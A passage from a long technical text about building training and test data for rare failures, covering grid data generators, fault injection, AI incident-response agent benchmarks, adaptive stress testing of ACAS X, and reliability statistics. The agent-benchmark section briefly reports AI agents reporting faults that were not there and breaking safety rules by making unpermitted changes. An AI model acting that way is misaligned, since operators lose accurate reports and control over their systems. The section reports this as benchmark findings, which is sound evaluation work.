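The rare test points came from the same generator as the combined training data, which inflates the 0.98. The other two columns are better evidence. Training on the combined dataset scored within 0.01 of training on the historical record when tested on historical points, and within 0.03 of training on uniform samples when tested on uniform points. Training on uniform samples alone lowered the score by 0.13 on historical points, the ones operators see every day. For a short circuit at another node, the drop was only 0.04.

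The third stage had a smaller effect. It raised the share of the less common label from 17% to 27%, and the score on test points similar to the training data from 0.92 to 0.94.

The historical record in this experiment was more informative than a real log would be. Bugaje and colleagues had transferred French demand to a different grid, so the less common label still made up 14% of the points, far more than the share of insecure points in the log of a well-run grid. A model trained on a real log would probably do worse. Bugaje and colleagues also generated the points with a simplified power flow calculation that ignores differences in voltage, so the experiment provides little evidence about limits that depend on voltage.

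Engineers can't simply merge datasets like these, because "secure" does not always mean the same thing in each. Za'ter and colleagues check damping, voltage and line loading as well as rotor angles, but their rotor test allows a separation of up to about 295 degrees. A point at which the rotors separate by 200 degrees is insecure by the 180-degree rule, but could count as secure in their data.

### Open data generators

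Researchers outside the industry can rarely obtain real grid data, and simulating a large dataset takes a lot of computation. Several free datasets and data generators have appeared since 2025, but not all of them include insecure states.

*PGLearn* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) contains more than 10 million samples from grids with up to 23,643 nodes. Each sample is a solved *optimal power flow*, meaning the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's limits. The samples vary demand by scaling it up or down across the whole grid, then changing each node's demand separately by up to 20%. The grid-wide scaling is important because independent changes mostly cancel out. If 1,000 equal demands each varied independently by up to 20%, total demand would typically move by only about 0.4%.

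The training and test sets in PGLearn contain only cases that the software could solve within all the limits, and a separate set holds the rest. Some samples have a line or generator missing, but the software then chooses new settings for the grid without it, so these samples are within the limits too. Samples within the limits may still be close to one. Gillioz and colleagues found that minimising cost under strict line limits nearly always left at least one line at exactly 100% of its capacity.

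*gridfm-datakit-v1* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order of these steps. Its generator finds the cheapest settings for the intact grid, removes one or more components, and recalculates the flows without changing the settings. This imitates a real outage before anybody has responded to it. In a test with at most one component removed, 79% of the scenarios had at least one overload, although only 1.2% of all lines and transformers were overloaded. Producing about 200,000 samples took less than 20 minutes on 20 processor cores for a 118-node grid, and 1,384 processor-hours for a 10,000-node grid.

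*PFΔ*, the benchmark that showed how badly models do near the maximum load if they have not trained there, generates insecure points by leaving several limits out of the optimisation. This produces many violations, but they are rather alike. Puech and colleagues found that every PFΔ scenario in their comparison had an overload and more than 75% broke the reactive power limits at the same two nodes. PFΔ also includes boundary points, which its developers found by raising the load until the power flow equations were about to have no solution. Its tests suggest that the variety of outages matters more than the number of samples. Models trained with single outages did better on double outages too, while cutting the amount of data made little difference to most models.

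Puech and colleagues set the top of their demand range at the point where the optimisation can no longer satisfy all the limits. A grid can often carry considerably more demand before its voltage collapses. *GENCO* (2026) used their generator to produce large datasets for its grid model, and compared the diversity of the generated data with control-room measurements from Hydro-Québec. The limited demand range may be one reason GENCO's voltage predictions went wrong at higher loads.

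The generator also excludes outages that would split the grid in two, and it drops the cases, usually less than 1%, in which the power flow calculation fails. Such a failure can mean that the grid has no workable state, or only that the software did not find one, and standard solvers don't indicate which. Some of the discarded cases may therefore be the most severe emergencies the generator produced.

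## Injecting faults and searching for failures with an adversary

Sampling supplies operating points, but a scenario also needs disturbances. Engineers can decide in advance which component to break and then watch the response, or they can have a program search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

### Breaking a component on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault in a simulator, on a test bench or in a live service. For the town's grid, the simplest version is to open one line in the simulator at a demand of 150 MW and record the flow on the other.

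A test bench adds some of the hardware and signals that surround a real system. *HIL Testbed-based Auto Feature Extraction and Data Generation Framework* (Mantha, Hussain and Ravikumar, 2024) describes tests on a small distribution grid with four nodes. The grid was simulated in real time on a dedicated machine and sent its readings through virtual sensors. A program chose each short circuit's type, location, electrical resistance and starting point in the alternating-current cycle, then recorded the voltages and currents at two nodes. The 11 types and four values of each other setting give 11 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 704 combinations, and the researchers produced 704 recordings. Each recording has a known cause, which records of real outages sometimes lack. However, the researchers had not yet trained a model on the recordings, and every recording contains a single short circuit on an otherwise healthy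 grid.

Cloud companies also inject faults into services that customers are using, a practice called *chaos engineering*. Netflix made it popular with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. This is tolerable because a cloud service runs in many copies. If one of 50 servers stops, the other 49 can take over its requests, and the engineers can end the experiment if errors increase. The town has only two lines, so shutting one off at a demand of 150 MW could cause a blackout.

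Chaos tools are good for testing whether a service survives a disturbance, but less good for testing whether anyone can repair it. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that these tools kill processes, drop network packets or slow down processors. Those are symptoms, and the only way to remove them is to switch off the tool. To test repair, an engineer has to plant a defect that somebody can find and correct, such as a wrong port number in a configuration file.

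### Testing AI agents on injected incidents

Companies have begun to use AI agents to deal with failures in cloud services. In such an agent, a language model reads logs and measurements, runs commands and chooses each next step. Real incidents are too rare and too confidential to test these agents on, so researchers build a working service, inject a fault and have the agent deal with it.

*AIOpsLab* (2025) did this with 48 problems. The best agent solved 59% of them, and 55% of those that required a repair. Some agents also reported a fault when the researchers had not injected one. In *ITBench* (Jha and colleagues, 2025), agents resolved only 11.4% of a harder set of incidents. In 2026, Clark and colleagues built a benchmark of 90 problems in which an agent has to explain the cause and then repair the service. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests only diagnosis, from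 recorded snapshots that the agent cannot change. No leading model reached 50% when the benchmark launched in May, but the top score on the live leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, has since risen to 56.2%. In October, Fu, Drabla and colleagues published 20 repair tasks in *Incident-Arena* (2026) and tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Highest success rate reported |
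|---|---|---|
| *AIOpsLab* | detect, locate, explain or repair a fault | 59.3% |
| ITBench, by Jha and colleagues | diagnose and repair | 11.4% |
| SREGym, by Clark and colleagues | diagnose and repair in the same run | 60.7% |
| ITBench-AA, by Artificial Analysis | diagnose from snapshots | 56.2% |
| Incident-Arena, by Fu and colleagues | repair | 64.3% |

These scores don't form a trend, because the tasks, models and scoring all differ. The scoring matters a great deal, since Clark and colleagues report that in 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, a program that just keeps restarting processes can clear the alert without fixing anything.

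Fu and colleagues used a stricter test. After the agent declares it has finished, customer traffic continues for three minutes, and the service must stay within its normal limits. The test program then restarts the service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, and checks that the agent made only permitted changes.

In 1,638 trials, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, but 672 of these trials still failed this test. In 340 of them, the only problem was that the service had not recovered. Sometimes the repair had not yet taken effect, but more often the agent had not cleared up damage left by the fault, such as a backlog of requests or duplicated records. In most of the other failures, the agent broke a safety rule, often because it went on adjusting settings that it had already put right. The success rate rose only from 39.2% when the models had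 the least time to reason to 43.8% when they had the most, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

In a power grid, too, removing a fault is different from recovering from it. Reclosing a tripped line doesn't restore power to the town if all its customers reconnect at once and overload the line. Training data for recovery therefore need to continue well past the repair. Human experts still seem to be much better at recovery. Fu and colleagues cite a benchmark on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, against 17.9% for the best automated system.

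### What a fixed list of faults misses

A benchmark can only show how an agent handles the faults that somebody thought of including. Clark and colleagues took 34 of their problems from earlier benchmarks, wrote 43 that resembled them and added 13 of new kinds, including disk errors and failures with several interacting causes. These were the shares of runs in which each agent both diagnosed and repaired the problem, with no distracting events added:

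| Agent | Problems from earlier benchmarks | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Stratus | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Codex | 57.8% | 15.4% |

Someone who had tested these agents only on the older problems would have expected them to handle about 60% of incidents. But the new problems may be harder, and there are only 13 of them, which at three runs each makes 39 runs per agent. When the researchers added distracting events, Claude Code's score on the new problems rose to 48.7%, close to its 52.0% on the old ones. The other two agents still did much worse on the new problems.

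One of the new problems shows why adding more single faults to the list would not be enough. A hotel booking service times out internal requests after 50 milliseconds and retries each one up to 30 times. It handles 3,000 requests a second until its processors briefly slow down. Every request then times out and is retried, which could raise the traffic to as many as 93,000 attempts a second. That load keeps the service too slow to answer within 50 milliseconds even after the processors recover. Engineers call this a *metastable failure*. It requires unsuitable settings, heavy traffic and a brief disturbance at the right time. No agent identified both of the interacting causes in any of the metastable problems.

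Testing every combination of faults is impractical. The benchmark's software can produce 3,623 single faults, each a type of fault in a particular component. If any two could occur together, there would be about 6.6 million pairs, not counting differences in timing.

Automation can lengthen the list. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) uses three AI agents that plan a fault, inject it into a clean system and check that it has the intended effects. They discard any case that fails the check after three corrections. This keeps badly constructed cases out, but it may also remove real faults whose effects nobody predicted. The grid data generators have a similar problem when they drop cases that their power flow software cannot solve.

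### Searching for the most likely failure

*Adversarial search* uses an optimiser instead of the list to search for disturbances that make the system under test fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) developed a version that looks for the most likely failure.

At each time step *t*, the simulator is in a state *sₜ*, and the search chooses a disturbance *xₜ*, such as a gust of wind or a change in another driver's speed. The engineers supply a model of how probable each disturbance is in that state, *p*(*xₜ* | *sₜ*). If *E* is the set of failure states and the scenario ends at step *n*, the task is to

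maximise ∏ *p*(*xₜ* | *sₜ*), subject to *sₙ* ∈ *E*,

where the product runs over all the steps before the last one.

The search has to learn which disturbances lead to failure, so Lee and colleagues turned the task into reinforcement learning. The adversary receives

- log *p*(*xₜ* | *sₜ*) at each step before the end;
- a bonus *R_E* if the scenario ends in failure;
- −*d* if it ends without one, where *d* is the *miss distance*, a measure of how close the system came to failing.

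Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum of the step rewards is highest for the most likely path. The search uses the miss distance to choose which harmless paths to develop further. Without it, the search could distinguish those paths only by their probability.

In the town, suppose demand is 150 MW and local generation is 60 MW. A failure is an overloaded line or a loss of supply, and *d* is the number of megawatts by which the most heavily loaded line stays below its limit. For illustration, assume that in a given half hour each line has a 1 in 10,000 chance of tripping, the generator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and demand has a 1 in 100 chance of jumping by 20 MW. With *R_E* = 0 and natural logarithms, the rewards are:

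| What happens | Probability | Sum of logs | Reward at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | about 1 | 0 | −55 | −55 |
| one line trips | 10⁻⁴ | −9.2 | −10 | −19.2 |
| both lines trip | 10⁻⁸ | −18.4 | 0 | −18.4 |
| one line trips and the generator fails | 10⁻⁷ | −16.1 | 0 | −16.1 |
| one line trips and demand jumps | 10⁻⁶ | −13.8 | 0 | −13.8 |

The search gets its best score from a line outage followed by a jump in demand, the most likely of the three failures. Losing one line alone scores better than an uneventful half hour, so the search moves toward it even though it isn't a failure.

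The units of *d* matter. If an engineer measured *d* in gigawatts, the uneventful half hour would score −0.055, better than any failure, and the adversary's best policy would be to do nothing. Lee and colleagues therefore require a large enough gap between the bonus and the penalty. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) ensures this with a large fixed penalty for every path that misses *E*.

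The reward is the same for every failure, whether it is an overload of 10 MW or the loss of the whole town. An engineer who cares mainly about severe failures therefore has to define *E* more narrowly.

The same method can test the labelling model if a failure is defined as an insecure operating point that the model labels "secure". The search then looks for the most likely changes in demand and generation that lead to such a point. A directed walk, by contrast, finds points near the security boundary regardless of how likely they are to occur or whether the model mislabels them.

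### Controlling a simulator through its random seeds

Large simulators often don't expose their internal state, and an outside program may be unable to set a gust of wind directly. Lee and colleagues got around this by controlling only the simulator's random numbers. A simulator generates these from a *seed*, a starting number that determines the whole sequence. If the search supplies the seed at every step, the same list of seeds always reproduces the same scenario.

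The simulator only needs to output the probability of each step, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance. The search returns to an earlier state by restarting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there.

The method for choosing seeds is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each branch of the tree is a seed, and each node represents the list of seeds used so far. One simulation goes as follows:

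1. Start at the root. At each node, decide whether to try a new seed or reuse an old one. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, a node visited *N* times may have about 0.5 × *N*^0.85 different seeds, which is 25 after 100 visits.
2. When reusing a seed *x* at node *s*, choose the one with the highest value of *Q*(*s*, *x*) + *c*√(log *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *x*)). *Q* is the average total reward that has followed this choice, *N*(*s*) and *N*(*s*, *x*) count visits to the node and uses of the seed, and *c* sets how strongly the search favours seeds it has rarely tried.
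3. On reaching a node that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the scenario with random seeds.
4. Update *Q* for every choice along the path, and save the list of seeds if its total reward is the best so far.

The limit in step 1 is necessary because there are so many seeds. If the search tried a new seed every time, it would never learn which earlier ones led to useful results.

This works with almost any simulator, but the search cannot take a promising disturbance and make it slightly stronger, because seeds 17 and 18 may produce completely different gusts. It can only record which seeds worked and try others.

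### Why likelihood matters

An adversary that is free to do anything will find failures that no design could prevent. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. No self-driving car could avoid the collision, and engineers learn nothing from it about how to improve the car. In a power grid, the equivalent is an adversary that disconnects every line at once.

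Engineers can also use likelihood to decide which failures to examine first. Koren and colleagues add that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other one. The bound holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they warn that the search can get stuck on a path that is only more likely than similar paths. The bound also applies only to individual paths. A thousand different paths with a probability of 1 in 10 million each would add up to 1 in 10,000, so estimating the total probability of failure requires other methods.

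All this depends on the probability model. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) argues that such a model may be impossible to build when the disturbances are separate decisions that depend on one another. In the paper's motorway simulation, the adversary controlled eight cars around a self-driving car. Each could accelerate, brake, keep going or change lanes to the left or right, which makes 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations at each step.

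They replaced the likelihood with human judgement. People labelled simulated traffic situations as dangerous or not, and a neural network learned to predict their labels. The adversary received more reward in situations the network predicted to be dangerous. When the network's prediction was uncertain, the reward relied more on the distance to the car ahead.

Judged by a published set of rules for safe driving, the resulting crashes involved more dangerous behaviour than those from a search that used only the distance. In one of the two starting situations, the median share of unsafe steps rose from 21% to 32%. But a scenario with many dangerous moments is not necessarily likely, so this version loses the ranking by probability that the original was designed to provide.

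### Near-collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested their method on prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The study defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

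The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so controlling random seeds was the practical choice. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instructions, using probabilities based on radar data. The pilots followed ACAS X's instructions exactly, after a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three seconds for later ones. The sensors had no noise.

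The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and an adversary then ran up to 2,000 simulations of each two-aircraft encounter to find the worst outcome, so these figures are not accident rates. Comparing them also doesn't show how much harder it is to keep three aircraft apart, because the starting positions for three aircraft came from a different model, in which all the aircraft were heading for the same spot.

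Several patterns lay behind the two-aircraft failures:

- The aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot had responded. In five seconds, an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses 125 feet. If this takes it below the other aircraft, an instruction to climb sends it back towards the danger.
- One aircraft turned or descended unusually fast, leaving little time to react.
- A pilot first did the opposite of what ACAS X had instructed and complied only after the delay. ACAS X resolved most of these cases.
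- An aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass.

Most failures combined several of these patterns. The last pattern is even rarer in reality than in the simulation. ACAS X also issues traffic alerts, which tell pilots about nearby aircraft well before the first instruction, and a pilot who knows about another aircraft is less likely to fly into its path. The simulator left out the effect of these alerts, so its probabilities for such manoeuvres were too high. This kind of error is more serious in a search for likely failures, because the search favours events whose probability the model overestimates.

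The three-aircraft tests revealed a fault in how the aircraft coordinate. Each pair of ACAS X units exchanges messages to decide which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others is supposed to stay level while those two pass around it. In some of the encounters the search found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. ACAS X gave all of them the same vertical speed to hold, and they flew towards each other without gaining any vertical separation.

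The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. The rediscovery is good evidence for the method, because the search found the problem without being directed to it. Likelihood also helps to rank failures. The example that Lee and colleagues describe had a probability density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, while another three-aircraft failure, in which one aircraft was trapped between two others, had a density of 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶. Because these are densities, they are useful only for comparing failures and don't give the chance that such an encounter will occur.

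### Comparing a new system with an old one

Before replacing a system, engineers want to know whether the new one fails anywhere that the old one did not. Lee and colleagues extended their method to look for such cases by running two copies of the simulator, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, on the same seeds. The disturbances matched until the systems' instructions made the aircraft behave differently. The adversary received the bonus if ACAS X failed and an equal penalty if TCAS did.

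Searches of 2,700 encounters produced 27,000 high-scoring paths. In 28 of these, ACAS X had a near-collision that TCAS avoided. With the roles reversed, the search found 39 near-collisions that only TCAS had. Several paths could come from one encounter, so it is fairer to compare the number of different starting situations, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. ACAS X also did better in ordinary simulations of large sets of encounters, where it reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17–54%.

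The individual cases are more informative than the totals. ACAS X alerts pilots later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one case, two aircraft approached each other vertically at more than 70 feet per second each, so the gap between them could shrink by 700 feet during a pilot's five-second delay. In another case, TCAS issued its first instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so obeying them brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed the instructions, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and they nearly collided as they crossed a third time.

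A grid operator could use the same approach before replacing one labelling model with another. It would search for likely operating points that are insecure and that the old model labelled correctly, but that the new model labels "secure". The new model could make such errors even if its average score is better.

### When a search finds nothing

The search found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues state that in these cases either no near-collision was possible or the search missed one, and that the result does not show which.

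The comparison with random simulation shows that the second possibility is real. With the same computing time on a laptop, random simulation found no near-collisions in 100 encounters, while the tree search found some in the same encounters. The tree search also found more when it was given more time, so some encounters that looked safe after a short search were not.

*Formal verification* can prove that a failure is impossible, because it covers every path through a mathematical model of the system. But engineers usually have to simplify the model of a large system or check only part of it, and the proof then applies only to what they checked.

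### Training grid controllers against an opponent

An adversary can also provide training data. A controller that trains on a simulated grid while the adversary disconnects lines has to practise recovering. It would rarely get that practice by training on the records of a well-run grid.

RTE, the French grid operator, has used this idea in a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. Competitors build controllers that keep a simulated grid running by changing its connections and the output of its generators. In the 2020 robustness contest, an opponent disconnected one of ten lines about once a day and kept it out of service for four hours. It chose lines at random, favouring heavily loaded ones.

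Limiting the opponent to one line at a time helps prevent extreme attacks, much as favoring likely disturbances does in adaptive stress testing. In the town, an unrestricted opponent would disconnect both lines whenever it could. Every controller would then receive the same penalty whatever it did, so none would learn anything.

A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won the contest. Its trained policy proposed a set of actions, and the controller simulated their effects before choosing one. Malik's shielded controller also simulates each action before carrying it out.

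The contest's opponent did not learn where a particular controller was weak, so it was closer to fault injection than to adversarial search. A controller could do well by preparing to lose any of those ten lines and still fail when it lost a different line, or two at once. An opponent that learned could look for such weaknesses, but the controller might become too cautious in ordinary operation unless the opponent was penalized for choosing unlikely outages.

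## Estimating how often failures happen when few or none are recorded

An adversarial search can show that the town's grid fails when a line trips and demand then jumps. An operator also needs to know how often the grid will fail from any cause. The log of a well-run system usually contains no failures, which is compatible with many different failure rates.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in each trial with the same small probability *p*, independently of all other trials. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean record would be unlikely, so statisticians rule out every value of *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

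(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the *rule of three*, *n* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/*n*. This means that a system with a higher failure probability would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, not that this system has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

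A year without a blackout therefore rules out only rates above three blackouts a year. To show that blackouts happen less than once in 50 years, the town would need 150 years without one. Only insecure operating points count as trials for the labelling model, because it can't miss a danger at a secure one. If it catches all 30 insecure points in a test, it might still miss up to 10% of such points in use.

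The trials also have to be independent, and a thousand readings from one calm afternoon are closer to a single trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that a vehicle's successive miles are independent. Surprisingly, it finds that a few failures can allow confidence in the vehicle to approach 100% after enough further testing. A likely reason is that a record without failures could mean either that the vehicle is safe or that its miles were all alike. Isolated failures among many safe miles make the second explanation less plausible.

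### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are no more dangerous. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

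Other goals take more driving, and more frequent events take less:

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show that a rate 20% below the human one is lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

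The second row requires about 96 failures. The third row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Few cars would cover the minimum of 275 million miles without a death. A car as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of doing so, and even one ten times safer would have about a one-in-four chance of a death over that distance.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objected to Kalra and Paddock's assumption of 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400, and 275 million miles in about five months. This is a fair criticism of the 400-year figure, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before selling its cars to the public, and a fleet of 100,000 on public roads would mostly carry customers. The software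 would also have to stay the same for those five months, since miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

Aviation faced this problem much earlier because its targets are stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so even 10,000 copies running continuously would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

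In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what somebody with no prior knowledge of a program should believe after it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about 1 chance in 1,000 of running another million. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, it must already have run a billion hours without one.

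Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first, and those that remain cause failures more rarely. In a military command system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure would give much confidence that it hadn't.

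Butler and Finelli identified one exception. A program that receives one input a month in service, but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, could show ultra-high reliability after 16 days of testing, because the evidence depends on the number of inputs, not the hours of testing. Flight computers don't qualify, since they handle ten or more inputs a second. The labelling model comes closer because it answers quickly and an operator consults it only every few minutes. But someone also has to find the right answer to each test input, which for this model means running the slow grid simulation.

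### Evidence from before the test

Before a car goes on the road, engineers check its design, test its parts and run it in simulation. This evidence can reduce the distance it has to drive to show that it is safe.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, worked out by how much. Their assessor makes only one claim in advance, namely a confidence *θ* that the car's death rate per mile is no higher than a demanding target *ε*. Many different sets of beliefs are consistent with that claim, and the method uses the least favourable one. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is below a less demanding bound *b* is then at least about

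*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*bn*)].

Suppose the target for a self-driving car is a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets this target needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence needs 476 million, more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

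Most of the confidence in the 69-million-mile case comes from the assessor's initial belief. A car slightly worse than a human driver would have a 47% chance of driving that far without a death, so the clean record only halves the assessor's doubt, from 10% to 5%. The final 95% confidence is therefore justified only if the initial 90% was. The method also never supports a claim stricter than *ε*, however far the car drives.

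A strong initial belief is hard to justify from a company's past successes alone. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has worked in all *n* of its previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will work again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten would still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next product misses its target.

### What near misses add

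Near misses are more common than failures, but counting them does not by itself tighten the upper bound on the failure rate. The failure rate equals the rate of near misses multiplied by the probability that a near miss turns into a failure. Suppose the town has 20 near misses in a year and no blackout. The rule of three limits that probability to 3/20, or 15%, and 15% of 20 is three blackouts a year. Applying the rule directly to one year without a blackout gives the same bound.

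Near misses reduce the uncertainty only if another source, such as physical tests, other towns' records or a simulator, supplies the probability that a near miss becomes a failure. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the town can expect a blackout about once in 50 years. The failures must also develop from the kind of event being counted. A count of overloaded lines is little help in estimating how often blackouts begin with a growing oscillation.

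The probability can also change as the system improves. Self-driving companies in California report *disengagements*, which occur when a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues warn that fewer disengagements do not show that a car is safer. As the software gets better, test drivers may come to trust it and be slower to take over when they should, which would account for part of the fall in disengagements. Judging companies by this number would also encourage them to lower it instead of making their cars safer.

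### Importance sampling

A simulator can run more trials than any fleet, but in plain simulation nearly all of them still end without a failure. Estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, as it does with a log. Suppose a grid fails when some disturbance, such as an error in the demand forecast, is more than four standard deviations above its average. If the disturbance is normally distributed, the probability of this is 0.0000317, so 100 failures would take about 3.2 million runs.

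*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the simulation and then gives each one less weight. Let *f*(*x*) be the true probability density of a disturbance *x*, and let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the disturbance causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is

*p* = ∫ *F*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*.

Multiplying and dividing by any other density *g*(*x*) leaves the result unchanged:

*p* = ∫ *F*(*x*) [*f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)] *g*(*x*) d*x*.

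The right-hand side is the average of *F*(*x*) *w*(*x*) when the disturbances come from *g*, where the weight is *w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*). The estimate is correct on average, or *unbiased*, if *g* is positive wherever a failure could occur. The weight corrects for sampling from *g* in the same way that 1/*s* corrected for the filter on a log, but engineers choose *g* themselves, so they don't have to guess the filter.

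For the disturbance that has to exceed 4, a good choice of *g* is a normal distribution centred on 4. The weight is then

*w*(*x*) = e^(−*x*²/2) / e^(−(*x*−4)²/2) = e^(8−4*x*).

Half of the runs now end in failure. A failed run with *x* = 4 counts as 0.00034 of a failure, and one with *x* = 5 as only 0.000006, because the new distribution raises the probability of larger disturbances by a larger factor. The average of *F*(*x*) *w*(*x*)² is about 5.5*p*². Subtracting *p*² gives a variance per run of 4.5*p*², so a relative error of 10% takes 4.5/0.1² = 450 runs, about 7,000 times fewer than with plain simulation.

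The ideal *g* would produce only failures, in their true proportions. Every weight would then equal *p*, so a single run would give the exact answer. But constructing this *g* requires already knowing *p*, as Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*. The usual substitute is the *cross-entropy method*, which runs some simulations, shifts *g* towards those that came closest to failure, and repeats until failures are common.

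Sarkar and Czarnecki tried a different kind of *g* for a car that cuts in front of a self-driving one. They described drivers by how much weight each gave to distance, time to collision and speed, and searched for the type of driver most likely to cause a crash. Their method was 33% faster than the cross-entropy method and about 10,000 times faster than plain simulation. Besides the probability of a crash, it showed what sort of driving led to the crashes.

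### How importance sampling goes wrong

The method's most dangerous error is to overlook a way the system can fail, which the normal distribution can also illustrate. Suppose the grid fails when the disturbance is above 4 or below −4, but the engineer knows only about the first case. The true probability of failure is 0.0000633. With *g* centred on 4, a sample has a chance of about 6 in 10¹⁶ of falling below −4, so any feasible study would give about 0.0000317, half the true value. The method is still unbiased in theory, because a sample below −4 would count for at least 26 billion failures if it ever occurred. The margin of error does not reveal the problem, since it is calculated from the same samples. A study of the Spanish grid that tested only lower voltages could have missed the 2025 blackout in this way, because voltages were rising at the time.

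Engineers can limit the error by drawing some samples from the true distribution. If these make up a tenth of the total, no weight can exceed 10, so one strange sample cannot dominate the result. Engineers still need a search, or somebody who knows the grid, to find the missing region.

A second difficulty arises when a scenario contains many random disturbances, because the weight of the whole scenario is the product of the weights at every step. Suppose *g* differs only slightly from *f* at each step, so that the squared weight averages 1.05 instead of 1. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight for the whole scenario is 1.6 after 10 steps, 130 after 100 steps and about 10²¹ after 1,000. A handful of runs with enormous weights then almost entirely determine the estimate. According to Liu and Feng, this exponential growth is why most tests of self-driving cars by importance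 sampling covered only short stretches of road with few other vehicles.

An error in *f* also carries over into the result. In the town's example, the 1 in 100 million probability of losing both lines in the same half hour assumes that they trip independently. If one in a hundred storms that take out one line also takes out the other, the probability is closer to 1 in a million. Engineers can correct this without new simulations by recalculating the weights of the old runs, as long as those runs include enough double outages.

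### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* avoids weights by dividing the path to a failure into stages. Suppose a blackout follows the loss of five lines, one after another, and the chance of reaching each stage from the one before is 0.1. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run 1,000 simulations from the normal state. About 100 of them lose a first line.
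2. Save the state of the grid in those 100 at the moment the line trips.
3. Start 1,000 new simulations from the saved states, using each state about ten times with different random numbers. About 100 of these lose a second line.
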